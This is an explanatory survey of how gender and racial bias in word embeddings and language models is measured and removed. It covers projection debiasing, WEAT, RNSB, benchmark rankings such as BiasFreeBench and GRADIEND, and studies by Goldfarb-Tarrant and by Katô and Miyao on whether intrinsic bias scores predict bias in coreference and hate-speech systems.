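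Researchers' expectations can distort the results further. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial stereotypes that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The researchers had accidentally swapped the two groups in their query, so it had actually matched "caucasian" to "criminal" and "black" to "police". They had looked for stereotypes among the top answers, and found some even with the wrong query.

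Zhang and colleagues offered a simpler explanation for the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The vectors for "man" and "woman" are very similar, with a cosine of 0.77, compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words. Subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" therefore changes the vector little. The program is not allowed to return "computer programmer" itself, so it returns a similar word, such as "homemaker", which has a cosine of 0.50 with it. Likewise, "man is to apple as woman is to ?" gives "apples", which has nothing to do with gender. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 550 pairs of words unrelated to gender, including many singulars and plurals, and the man–woman query returned the second word of the pair in 22% of cases.

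They extended this criticism to the newer method, arguing that it only returns pairs of similar words. That claim is too strong. The limit on distance ensures that the words are similar, but the method then ranks the remaining pairs by how closely they match the direction from "he" to "she". Similarity alone would not bring so many pairs like queen–king and sister–brother to the top.

Their explanation of the original analogy is also incomplete. It shows why the answer had to be close to "computer programmer", but not why "homemaker" came ahead of other nearby words. Gender may well be the reason, since "homemaker" was the most female occupation when Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the direction from "he" to "she". One could test this by checking whether "homemaker" is already the nearest neighbour of "computer programmer" when the query contains no gendered words. If it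 were, the analogy would be no evidence of gender bias.

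## Debiased embeddings that pass one test and fail another

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured gender bias in embeddings because they wanted to remove it. Their method, projection debiasing, deletes the part of a word's vector that lies along the gender direction. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for fairness research, still includes a version of the method for language models.

### How projection debiasing works

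The method has four steps:

1. Find the gender direction g, the first principal component of the differences within the ten base pairs, scaled to length 1.
2. Decide which words to leave alone, since "queen" and "father" should stay gendered. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 such words with the help of dictionary definitions. They then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the Google News embedding. All other words count as neutral.
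3. Neutralise. For each neutral word, subtract the gender part and rescale the rest to length 1: w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖
4. Equalise. For pairs such as (grandmother, grandfather), average the parts that lie outside the gender direction, then give the two words equal and opposite gender parts. "Babysit" is now exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather".

Suppose the gender direction g is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "nurse" is (0.48, 0.60, 0.64). The gender part is 0.48. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.60, 0.64), and rescaling to unit length gives (0, 0.68, 0.73).

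Every neutral word now has a cosine of exactly 0 with g, so the direct bias of the embedding is also 0. Scores that use an equalised pair (x, y) are 0 too. The difference x − y lies entirely along g, and the neutral word w has no component left in that direction, so w · (x − y) = 0, as Bolukbasi and colleagues themselves proved. RIPA divides this product by a length, so it also gives 0. A score of zero confirms that the program did the subtraction correctly, but it does not measure gender information in the rest of the vector.

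Crowd workers also rated the top 150 she–he analogies, judging 19% of them stereotyped before debiasing and 6% afterwards. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to ?" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and performance on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed. Human ratings are better evidence than a score that has to be zero after debiasing. But the analogies still came from the she–he direction, so the workers saw mainly the kind of bias that the method removes.

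Bolukbasi and colleagues also knew that gender could affect similarities between neutral words, which they called indirect bias. They ranked occupations along a line from "football" to "softball". In the original embedding, the five furthest towards "softball" included "receptionist" and "waitress". After debiasing, the top five included "infielder" and "major leaguer" instead, although "bookkeeper" stayed. They called this result promising but had no ground truth for how much of such a similarity comes from gender.

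### Recovering a word's former gender lean

Gonen and Goldberg tested two debiased embeddings for gender information outside the gender direction. The first was the Google News embedding after projection. The second was GN-GloVe, from a 2018 paper led by Jieyu Zhao, which is debiased during training. The training pushes gender information into the last number of each vector, which the user can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg compared GN-GloVe with an ordinary GloVe embedding trained on the same text.

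They first removed words that are gendered by definition. For the clustering test, they took the 500 most female and 500 most male of the remaining words, judged by their projection on the he–she direction before debiasing. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the debiased vectors into two groups without any information about gender, and checked how well the groups matched the words' original gender lean. A match of 50% would be chance.

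The classifier test used the 5,000 most gendered words. A classifier trained on 1,000 of them had to predict whether each of the other 4,000 leaned male or female before debiasing. The neighbour test correlated each word's original lean with the share of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours.

| Test | Google News, before | Google News, after | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
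| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

All the figures fall, but none comes close to the level expected if the gender information were gone. The two accuracy tests also rank the embeddings differently, with GN-GloVe doing better on clustering and the projected Google News embedding doing better on the classifier test.

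Gonen and Goldberg then repeated three WEAT tests, on career and family, mathematics and the arts, and science and the arts. They used first names to represent gender because the debiasing methods already handle words like "girl" and "brother" well. All three results were still statistically significant in both embeddings, though the science result in the Google News embedding was only just significant (p = 0.0467). So whether a debiased embedding passes WEAT can depend on which gender words the researcher chooses.

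The most gendered words include "bra" and "breastfeeding" on the female side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the male side, so the clusters may partly separate clothing and family from sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted debiasing to preserve such groupings, and listed associations among fashion words and among football words as examples. We therefore can't tell from the 92.5% accuracy how much of the grouping reflects stereotype and how much reflects ordinary topic.

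Gonen and Goldberg would probably answer that the distinction matters little to someone applying for a job. A program that screens résumés can learn to prefer words typical of men's résumés without using "he" or "she", and the debiased vectors still allow this. This is a good reason to distrust the embeddings, though Gonen and Goldberg did not build such a program.

### Why words stay grouped

An embedding with 300 numbers per word has 299 other directions after projection. Take two vectors of length 1 with cosine c and gender parts a and b. After both lose their gender parts, their cosine is

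(c − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

In an invented example, "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.60 and gender parts of 0.3 each. Projection lowers their cosine to (0.60 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.56. If "engineer" has a gender part of −0.3 and a cosine of 0.20 with "nurse", projection raises that cosine to (0.20 + 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.32. The gap has narrowed, but "nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist" than to "engineer". These gender parts are also large compared with the average size of 0.08 for occupations in the Google News embedding. With gender parts of that average size, projection would hardly change the cosine of 0.60.

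Projection matters for words that have little in common besides a gender association. By Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". Words for two office or hospital jobs, however, share many contexts unrelated to "he" and "she".

One response is to remove more directions. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes a 2020 method called Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), whose inventors argued that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats. But if the procedure runs until linear classifiers fail, their failure is no longer independent evidence that the debiasing worked, so a researcher needs a different test, such as clustering or a non-linear classifier.

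### The case for projection

Ethayarajh and colleagues defended projection with a proof. Word2vec and GloVe in effect compress a huge table M, whose entry for two words reflects how often they occur together. In their proof, a word w is unbiased with respect to a pair (x, y) if M(w, x) = M(w, y). If "door" is unbiased with respect to (male, female), for example, swapping its entries for those two words would not affect the embedding.

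Projection makes w · (x − y) zero, so w · x = w · y. Under the assumptions of the proof, these dot products are proportional to the table entries, so the entries are equal too. Debiasing the vectors is therefore equivalent to training on text that has no bias with respect to the chosen pairs.

The proof has several conditions:

- The embedding must reproduce the table exactly.
- The vectors that represent words as contexts must be scaled copies of the ordinary word vectors.
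- The word vectors must keep their original lengths.
- The projection must remove every direction that the differences between paired words span, rather than a single principal component.

Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled all vectors to length 1 and removed one direction, so the guarantee does not cover the Google News embedding that Gonen and Goldberg tested.

It also covers only the pairs that define the projection. A word debiased with (man, woman) may still lean towards "policewoman" over "policeman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this as a reason why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender. The two sides don't dispute that result, but they differ over what counts as remaining bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider a word still biased if its table entries for the two members of a named pair are unequal, while Gonen and Goldberg consider it still biased if someone can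 recover its former lean from its vector or neighbours.

Adding more pairs would probably not settle the disagreement. Even if "nurse" and "receptionist" each occurred equally often with every male word and its female counterpart in a collection of text, both could still occur near "appointment" and "reception desk", and their vectors would still be close. The embedding would then meet the first standard but might fail the second.

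People who accept projection still have to decide which words to project. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the extended list of gendered words from 2016 included "wolf cub" and left out "godfather". With that list, projection preserved 16.5% of strongly gendered appropriate analogies and 80.0% of the stereotyped ones. With their own rule for choosing words, it preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones.

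These figures differ greatly from the crowd workers' judgments, partly because the tests differ. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated new analogies after debiasing, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues used a Wikipedia embedding and checked whether known analogies remained. The latter test is also partly circular, because it uses RIPA to decide which analogies are strongly gendered. *OSCaR* (2020) adds that projection can remove legitimate associations, such as the one between "pregnant" and "female".

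### One language model, six scores

The same difficulty arises with contextual models. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, applied three debiasing techniques to BERT-large and to ALBERT-large, a related model. Context-debias retrains the model so that the vectors of stereotyped words are at right angles to those of gender words. Sent-debias applies projection to the vector of a whole sentence. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) continues training the model on text with the gender words swapped.

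They scored each version with two existing intrinsic metrics, SEAT and the log probability bias score (LPBS). SEAT adapts WEAT to sentences, and LPBS compares the probabilities the model gives to a word such as "nurse" in female and male contexts. They also trained a probing classifier to distinguish the vectors of female words from those of male words, then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". An accuracy of 0.5 would mean the classifier could not detect the stereotype, and a confidence of 0 would mean its predictions were completely uncertain.

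Finally, they trained each version to predict occupations from biographies in Bias in Bios. They measured the gap in true positive rates between women and men, and how much predictions change when the gender words in a text change (the "swap score"). Lower values are better in every column.

| BERT-large | SEAT effect size | LPBS | Probing accuracy | Probing confidence | True positive gap | Swap score |
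|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.675 | 0.886 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.180 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| Sent-debias | 1.675 | 0.322 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| CDA | 1.148 | 0.351 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.132 | 0.047 |

Context-debias is by far the best technique according to SEAT but worse than no debiasing according to LPBS. Sent-debias has the best LPBS score and no effect on SEAT. It also reduces the probing classifier's confidence almost to zero but leaves its accuracy nearly unchanged, so the stereotype is weaker but another classifier can still use it. CDA improves both SEAT and LPBS but hardly affects probing accuracy.

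Some of this disagreement comes from using metrics that don't suit the debiasing technique. Tokpo and colleagues point out that Sent-debias does not alter the model's inner layers, which makes the usual version of LPBS unsuitable for it. The table uses a different version, which ranks Sent-debias and CDA in the opposite order.

The true positive gaps are all within the margins of error of 0.02 to 0.03, so none of the techniques clearly made the occupation classifier fairer by that measure. The swap score is an exception to the paper's generally negative conclusion, because Sent-debias lowered it for both models on both the biographies and a second task, toxic comment detection. In three of those four cases the true positive gap rose, though again within the margins of error.

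Changing the task's training data often helped more. In toxic comment classification, swapping gender words in that data lowered ALBERT's true positive gap from 0.077 to 0.037 and its swap score from 0.143 to 0.012. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports mixed later evidence on whether intrinsic debiasing carries over to applications.

### Rankings of debiasing methods in 2025

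*A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that many papers introduce their own metric to show that their debiasing method works, and rarely use independently designed metrics. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a method works only if it reduces gender information in every layer of the model. Scoring many methods on more than one test also makes it harder to choose a flattering metric.

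In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) ranked debiasing methods for seven models, from BERT to two small Llama models. They ranked the methods by SEAT and by StereoSet, a benchmark that compares a model's preference for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical text. GRADIEND is their own method, which changes the model's weights. The table gives some of their average ranks for racial bias, scaled so that higher is better.

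| Version | StereoSet | SEAT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND, Asian/White | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| GRADIEND, Asian/Black | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| CDA (without the Llama models) | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Untouched | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The untouched models rank last on StereoSet and joint first on SEAT. GRADIEND for Asian/Black has nearly the reverse ranks but the same mean, so a reader who saw only the mean column would miss the disagreement. However, no method improved SEAT significantly for race, and some of the differences in the SEAT column may be noise.

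The two metrics agreed better on gender, where a combination of GRADIEND and INLP came first on both. But Drechsel and Herbold also made a version meant to be biased towards women. On StereoSet, it ranked about as high as the version meant to be neutral (0.51 and 0.50), but on SEAT it ranked much lower (0.21 and 0.42).

Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared eight methods on the answers of chat models. One test set, BBQ, has short questions that the text does not answer, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user is productive. The other, FairMT-Bench, has conversations of five turns. The score is the percentage of unbiased responses. On BBQ, anti-stereotypical answers count as unbiased, so a model that always picked the wheelchair user would score 100% on that question. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

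| Method | What it does | BBQ (rank) | FairMT-Bench (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Help | The model rewrites the prompt before answering | 95.5 (1) | 78.8 (8) |
| Chain of thought | The prompt asks for step-by-step thinking to avoid bias | 82.8 (2) | 94.4 (1) |
| Task vector | Subtracts the weight changes caused by biased training | 82.8 (3) | 80.6 (7) |
| Self-Reflection | The model checks and revises its answer | 82.7 (4) | 83.0 (4) |
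| Direct preference optimisation | Trains the model to prefer anti-stereotypical responses to stereotypical ones | 58.6 (5) | 82.5 (5) |
| Self-Awareness | The prompt warns about bias | 52.6 (6) | 89.2 (2) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model on anti-stereotypical responses only | 52.1 (7) | 82.1 (6) |
| Safe RLHF | Trains the model to be helpful and harmless | 46.1 (8) | 88.7 (3) |

Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings is −0.29, which with only eight methods is not evidence of a relationship in either direction. Self-Help drops from first to last. Xu and colleagues attribute its weaker results on FairMT-Bench to the long conversations, which are harder to rewrite without changing their meaning.

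A method that ranks well on a bias test can also make the model worse in other ways. The task vector method lowered Llama's accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning by 34 percentage points. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four other methods on ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias, such as gender, often increased another, such as religion.

Some rankings are more stable. Xu and colleagues tested seven models, and chain of thought ranked first on FairMT-Bench for all seven and on BBQ for five.

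## Whether the Word Embedding Association Test predicts bias in applications

Early tests of whether debiased embeddings make applications fairer had opposite results. Zhao and colleagues, who created WinoBias, replaced the GloVe vectors in their neural coreference system with vectors debiased by projection. In a version of the system trained on text with anonymised names, this reduced the F1 gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences from 21.3 to 7.9 points on Type 1 sentences and from 16.1 to 0.9 on Type 2.

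Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, found that debiasing word embeddings can make occupation prediction less fair. They trained classifiers on Bias in Bios and averaged the size of the gap in true positive rates between men and women over the 28 occupations. They also trained a probing classifier to guess a person's gender from each occupation classifier's internal representation of the biography.

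| Input | Accuracy on occupations | True positive gap | Accuracy in guessing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.86 |
| GloVe, gender words deleted from the text | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.68 |
| Projection of neutral words only | 0.807 | 0.119 | 0.88 |
| Projection of all words | 0.817 | 0.069 | 0.66 |

About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral. Prost and colleagues argue that in the original embedding, the gender components of these words' vectors are mostly noise, which hides the clear gender signal from words like "he" and "she". The usual projection, applied only to neutral words, removes the noise and leaves that signal, while projecting every word removes the signal too.

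Both debiased embeddings have a WEAT score of zero when the test compares neutral words with the equalised gender pairs. The usual projection always produces this score, and so does projecting every word, because "he" and "she" then have the same vector. The two embeddings nevertheless have different true positive gaps, 0.119 and 0.069.

Measuring a correlation requires more than a few embeddings, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models on embeddings with many different levels of bias.

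### Making embeddings more and less biased

The researchers started with word2vec and fastText embeddings. FastText builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences in the word, so "childish" shares some of its vector with "child". They debiased each embedding to varying degrees and "overbiased" it by running the same methods in reverse. For every version, they calculated the WEAT effect size, trained an application on the vectors and measured the gap between groups. The vectors stayed fixed during training.

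Dataset balancing, one of the two methods, changes the text before anyone trains an embedding on it. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, devised it for a toxic-comment detector. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but only 0.5% of all comments, so the detector learned to treat the word itself as toxic. They added 4,620 harmless texts containing such words to the 127,820 comments.

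Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed sentences instead of adding them. To debias an embedding, they deleted some sentences that fit the stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper". To overbias it, they deleted sentences that went against the stereotype, such as "He was a talented housekeeper". They never removed more than 5% of the text.

The other method, Attract-Repel, changes the vectors after training. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced it to improve word vectors with information from dictionaries and similar resources. The algorithm pulls synonyms together, pushes antonyms apart, and penalizes moving vectors too far from their original positions. For debiasing, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues entered pairs like (she, analyst) as synonyms and pairs like (she, housekeeper) as antonyms.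 For overbiasing, they swapped the two lists.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided projection because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves most of a word's neighbours in place. They expected it to change WEAT scores without changing the application. They instead used balancing and Attract-Repel, which do rearrange the clusters of words. This gave WEAT a better chance of predicting the gaps, so a weak correlation is stronger evidence that it predicts them poorly.

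Both methods act on lists of words. For English, the researchers merged the words from three WEAT tests, which link gender to career and family, to mathematics and the arts, and to science and the arts. They added the 100 nearest neighbours of these words in another embedding and removed odd ones by hand, which left lists of 200 to 400 words.

They measured the application gap in two ways, by recall ("equality of opportunity") and by precision ("predictive parity"). The two measures can disagree, and they had opposite signs in the invented hiring example. The appendix gives a formula for predictive parity that compares false positive rates, but the main text uses precision, and so do the results below. The paper also describes WEAT as a difference in mean similarity but gives a formula that uses the maximum, which is probably a misprint.

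### Rebuilding the Spanish word lists

Spanish versions of the WEAT lists already existed, but they were very literal translations from English. "Firearms" was translated as "arma de fuego", though most Spanish speakers would just say "armas". The list of names still included "Amy", which is rare in Spanish-speaking countries and sounds upper-class there.

Grammatical gender caused a more serious problem, because nouns of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. Most of the nouns for science and the arts are feminine in Spanish, including "ciencia", "geometría", "escultura" and "novela". Suppose grammar alone moves every feminine noun 0.10 closer to the female words. If all eight science nouns are feminine but only six of the eight art nouns are, science will seem more female than art by an average of 0.10 − 0.075 = 0.025, even if the text contains no stereotype.

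Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced most of the abstract nouns with pairs of masculine and feminine words, such as "científico" and "científica" for science and "escultor" and "escultora" for the arts. This balances grammatical gender but also changes what the test measures, since many of the new words refer to people who do science or art rather than to the fields.

They also needed a new test for bias against migrants. It compares how close two lists of names are to pleasant and unpleasant words. One list has names like Agustina and Joaquín, and the other has names like Yamileth and Brayan. The names come from a 2013 study in which 40 people judged 60 first names by social class. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reasoned that class is closely correlated with being a migrant, so the test may measure attitudes to class as much as to migration.

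Coreference could not be tested in Spanish because grammatical gender often reveals whom a pronoun refers to. The Spanish experiments therefore cover only hate speech, with tweets about women and about migrants.

### Results by task, language and algorithm

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between WEAT scores and application bias in few combinations of task and embedding. If WEAT were a dependable guide to application bias, every combination should show one.

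| Task and type of bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive for precision and recall | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall; for recall, positive with Attract-Repel and negative with balancing | Same pattern, but stronger |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision | Positive for recall, with balancing only |

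Word2vec and fastText may differ in coreference because fastText builds word vectors from letter sequences. Changing the contexts of one word in the training text also affects every other word that shares a sequence with it, so fastText vectors are harder to debias in a controlled way. The Spanish results are the weakest evidence because there were fewer Spanish embeddings, their WEAT scores were close together, and first names are rare on Twitter, where people use account names instead. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think the one positive result for migrants is probably noise.

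The opposite signs in English hate speech are harder to dismiss. They appear with both embedding algorithms, and they cancel out when all the results are combined. Take an invented case with three embeddings per method:

| WEAT effect size | Recall gap after Attract-Repel | Recall gap after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 1 | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 3 points | 1 point |

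Pearson's coefficient is 1 for Attract-Repel, −1 for balancing and 0 for all six embeddings together. An embedding with a WEAT score of 0 could have a recall gap of 1 point or 3, depending on which method lowered its score. The real correlations that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found were only moderate, but a developer who used Attract-Repel to lower WEAT would still tend to shrink the recall gap, while one who used balancing would tend to widen it.

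Even without debiasing, the two algorithms gave different precision gaps. The hate speech detector built on fastText was 10 points more precise for tweets targeting men than for tweets targeting women, while the one built on word2vec was 4 points less precise. With both, recall was 6 points lower for tweets targeting men.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. Their experiments support this for the standard word lists. But the English lists cover careers, mathematics, science and the arts, and it is not obvious why these should predict how well a detector recognises insults.

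### Taking WEAT's words from the test data

None of the 40 occupations in WinoBias appears in the three standard WEAT tests, whose career list consists of words like "salary" and "corporation". Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had nevertheless considered WEAT and WinoBias closely matched because both use common career words. Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments to see whether this mismatch explained the weak correlations.

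Katô and Miyao built a WEAT test from WinoBias. The target words are the dataset's stereotypically male and female occupations, and the attribute words are "he" and "him" for men and "she" and "her" for women.

They also used a wider range of settings for the two modification methods. For balancing, they kept each unwanted sentence with a probability from 0 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, for both debiasing and overbiasing, which gave 20 embeddings. They used 12 settings of Attract-Repel in each direction, which gave another 24. With the original, that makes 45 embeddings for each algorithm and set of modification words.

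For comparison with WEAT, they included a second intrinsic metric, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB). Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, had proposed it as a way to compare more than two groups at once. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the vectors of positive words from those of negative words, then applied it to words for nationalities or religions. If f(kᵢ) is the probability that the classifier calls identity word kᵢ negative, that word's share of the total is

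pᵢ = f(kᵢ) / Σ f(kⱼ)

With t identity words, each should have a share of 1/t. RNSB measures the distance from this ideal by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

RNSB = Σ pᵢ log(t pᵢ)

The score is 0 when all shares are equal. For nationalities, Sweeney and Najafian got 0.62 with GloVe, 0.19 with word2vec and 0.01 with ConceptNet, an embedding that combines several sources.

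This formula has no sign. With two groups, shares of 0.75 and 0.25 give an RNSB of 0.13 whichever group has the larger share, so a user can't tell a stereotyped embedding from one that debiasing has pushed too far the other way. Katô and Miyao used a signed version for two word lists, T₁ and T₂:

RNSB = [f(T₂) − f(T₁)] / [f(T₁) + f(T₂)]

Here f(T) is the average probability for the words in a list. They also replaced positive and negative words with the attribute words each test required. For WinoBias, the classifier learns to distinguish "he" and "him" from "she" and "her", and f is the average probability that it labels an occupation female. If the average is 0.6 for stereotypically female jobs and 0.2 for stereotypically male ones, RNSB is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

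The table gives Spearman's coefficient between each intrinsic score and the WinoBias gap in F1.

| Embedding and sentences | WEAT, WinoBias words | RNSB, WinoBias words | WEAT, career/family | WEAT, maths/arts | WEAT, science/arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Type 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| word2vec, Type 2 | 0.91 | 0.60 | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| fastText, Type 1 | 0.91 | 0.66 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
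| fastText, Type 2 | 0.89 | 0.58 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

WEAT's correlations with the performance gaps, including those in precision and recall, ranged from 0.83 to 0.91 when the test used the WinoBias words and from −0.22 to 0.11 when it used the standard lists. All the correlations found with the WinoBias words, and only those, were statistically significant. FastText, which had shown no correlation in the original study, did as well as word2vec.

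RNSB did less well, and embeddings with nearly the same RNSB score often had very different WinoBias gaps. One reason could be that its classifier was trained on only four words, each represented by a vector of 300 numbers. Many different boundaries can separate four points in 300 dimensions, and they can divide the occupations differently.

### Why a WEAT score of zero still leaves a gap

Katô and Miyao warn against replacing WinoBias with WEAT, even after finding such high correlations. When WEAT was zero, the coreference system still had an F1 gap of about 0.1, or 10 points on the scale that Zhao and colleagues use. A correlation coefficient can't show this, because adding 10 points to every gap doesn't change the coefficient. WEAT could therefore rank embeddings roughly correctly by fairness without showing that even the best of them is unfair.

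The remaining gap probably comes from the coreference system's own training data. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the people referred to by gendered pronouns in that data are male, and that mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. They also trained the system on the original data plus a gender-swapped copy.

| Neural system, names anonymised | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap |
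|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Debiased embedding | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Gender-swapped data added | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Both | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The debiased embedding alone left a Type 1 gap of 7.9 points, close to Katô and Miyao's 10. Adding the swapped data removed most of the remaining gap. WEAT measures only the embedding, so it could not have detected bias from the training data.

### Why hate speech remained hard to predict

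For hate speech, Katô and Miyao had to find suitable words in the tweets. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how common a word is under one label with how common it is overall:

PMI(label, word) = log₂(frequency of the word in tweets with that label / frequency of the word in all tweets)

A word that makes up 0.20% of the text in hateful tweets and 0.05% of all text has a PMI of log₂ 4 = 2. Katô and Miyao chose words by hand from those with the highest PMI for each label. They also added racial bias, using a statistical model of dialect to sort the tweets into white-sounding and African-American-sounding ones.

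Some correlations between WEAT and performance in hate speech detection should be negative. If male words move closer to hateful words, the gender version of WEAT rises, and the detector will label more tweets about men as hateful. It will catch more of the real hate speech against men, which raises recall for men, but it will also raise more false alarms, which lowers precision for men. For race, the expected signs are reversed because Katô and Miyao defined WEAT so that a higher score means white-sounding words are closer to harmless words.

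| Gap | Expected sign | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, precision | − | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| Gender, recall | + | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Race, precision | + | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Race, recall | − | −0.20 | −0.13 |

Katô and Miyao write that these results do not match their expectations well, because the correlations are small. All eight have the expected sign, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions in the same detector. Only the correlation of 0.33 was statistically significant (p = 0.021). If WEAT had no relationship to hate speech detection and all 12 tests, including those for F1, were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 22%. There may be a weak relationship, but it would be too weak to help anyone choose an embedding.

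Given these expected signs, a negative correlation between WEAT and the precision gap could mean that WEAT is working as it should. The original study's requirement of a positive correlation in every graph was therefore too strict for hate speech.

The extracted words may partly explain the weak correlations. The "unhateful" list for gender includes "long", "national" and a dash, and the white-sounding words include "automatically" and "weeks". These words are more frequent in one group of tweets than in the other but have little to do with hatred or race. With fastText, the extracted words predicted the gender gap in recall no better than the standard lists (0.21, compared with 0.22 to 0.24).

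Katô and Miyao suggest a deeper reason. In WinoBias, a system has to link an occupation to a pronoun, and WEAT measures how close the same occupation and pronoun are in the embedding. Whether a tweet is hate speech depends on more than the words in it, since people also use hateful words in harmless tweets. If they are right, better word lists would help only a little.

### Matching the measurement or matching the manipulation

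Katô and Miyao changed both WEAT's word lists and the embeddings it measured, so the jump from almost no correlation to 0.9 in coreference is weaker evidence than it seems that WEAT works when its words match the application. When they measured WEAT with the standard lists, they had used expanded versions of those lists to debias and overbias the embeddings. When they measured it with the WinoBias words, they had used expanded WinoBias lists instead. The two results share only the original, unmodified embeddings.

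| Words used to modify the embeddings | WEAT measured with standard lists | WEAT measured with WinoBias words |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | Not reported |
| Expanded WinoBias lists | Not reported | 0.83 to 0.91 |

One possible explanation, from Katô and Miyao, is that the standard lists measure the wrong stereotype. Another is that modifying an embedding with the standard lists hardly changes how it represents occupations. In that case, the WinoBias gap would vary mostly by chance, and no intrinsic metric could predict it well. Modifying the occupation words themselves would produce large differences in the gap, which are much easier to predict.

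A simple model shows how much the second explanation could matter. Suppose the WinoBias gap equals b times the true gender association of the occupations, W, plus random noise. If σ_W and σ_noise are the standard deviations of the association and the noise, Pearson's coefficient between W and the gap is

r = bσ_W / √(b²σ_W² + σ_noise²)

If b and σ_noise are both 1, the coefficient is 2 / √5 = 0.89 when the embeddings differ widely in W (σ_W = 2) and 0.2 / √1.04 = 0.20 when they differ little (σ_W = 0.2). The coefficient falls only because the range of bias in the embeddings is narrower, while the relationship between association and gap and the quality of the measurement stay the same.

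Both explanations could be partly right. Words for mathematics and poetry probably predict errors about carpenters and nurses less accurately than the names of those jobs do. But the published correlations don't show how much of the increase comes from better measurement.

With the standard lists, Katô and Miyao also did not reproduce the clearest positive result of the study they were re-examining. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found a moderate positive correlation for word2vec in coreference. Using the same three tests, Katô and Miyao found correlations between 0.03 and 0.11 on Type 1 sentences and between −0.16 and −0.09 on Type 2.

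They had changed several details that could explain the difference:

- They trained on 3.1 billion words of Wikipedia, about seven times as many as in the original study.
- They converted all the text to lower case.
- They used other settings for Attract-Repel.
- They expanded the lists with the 10 nearest neighbours of each word instead of 100, because the longer lists included mistakes such as "girly" among the male words.

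The shorter lists may be the most important change. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give "housekeeper" and "analyst" as examples of words they modified, and both are WinoBias occupations. If their longer lists included many more occupations, the modification would have changed the WinoBias gap more, and even the standard WEAT tests might have tracked that change to some extent. That would support the second explanation, but checking it would require comparing the expanded lists.

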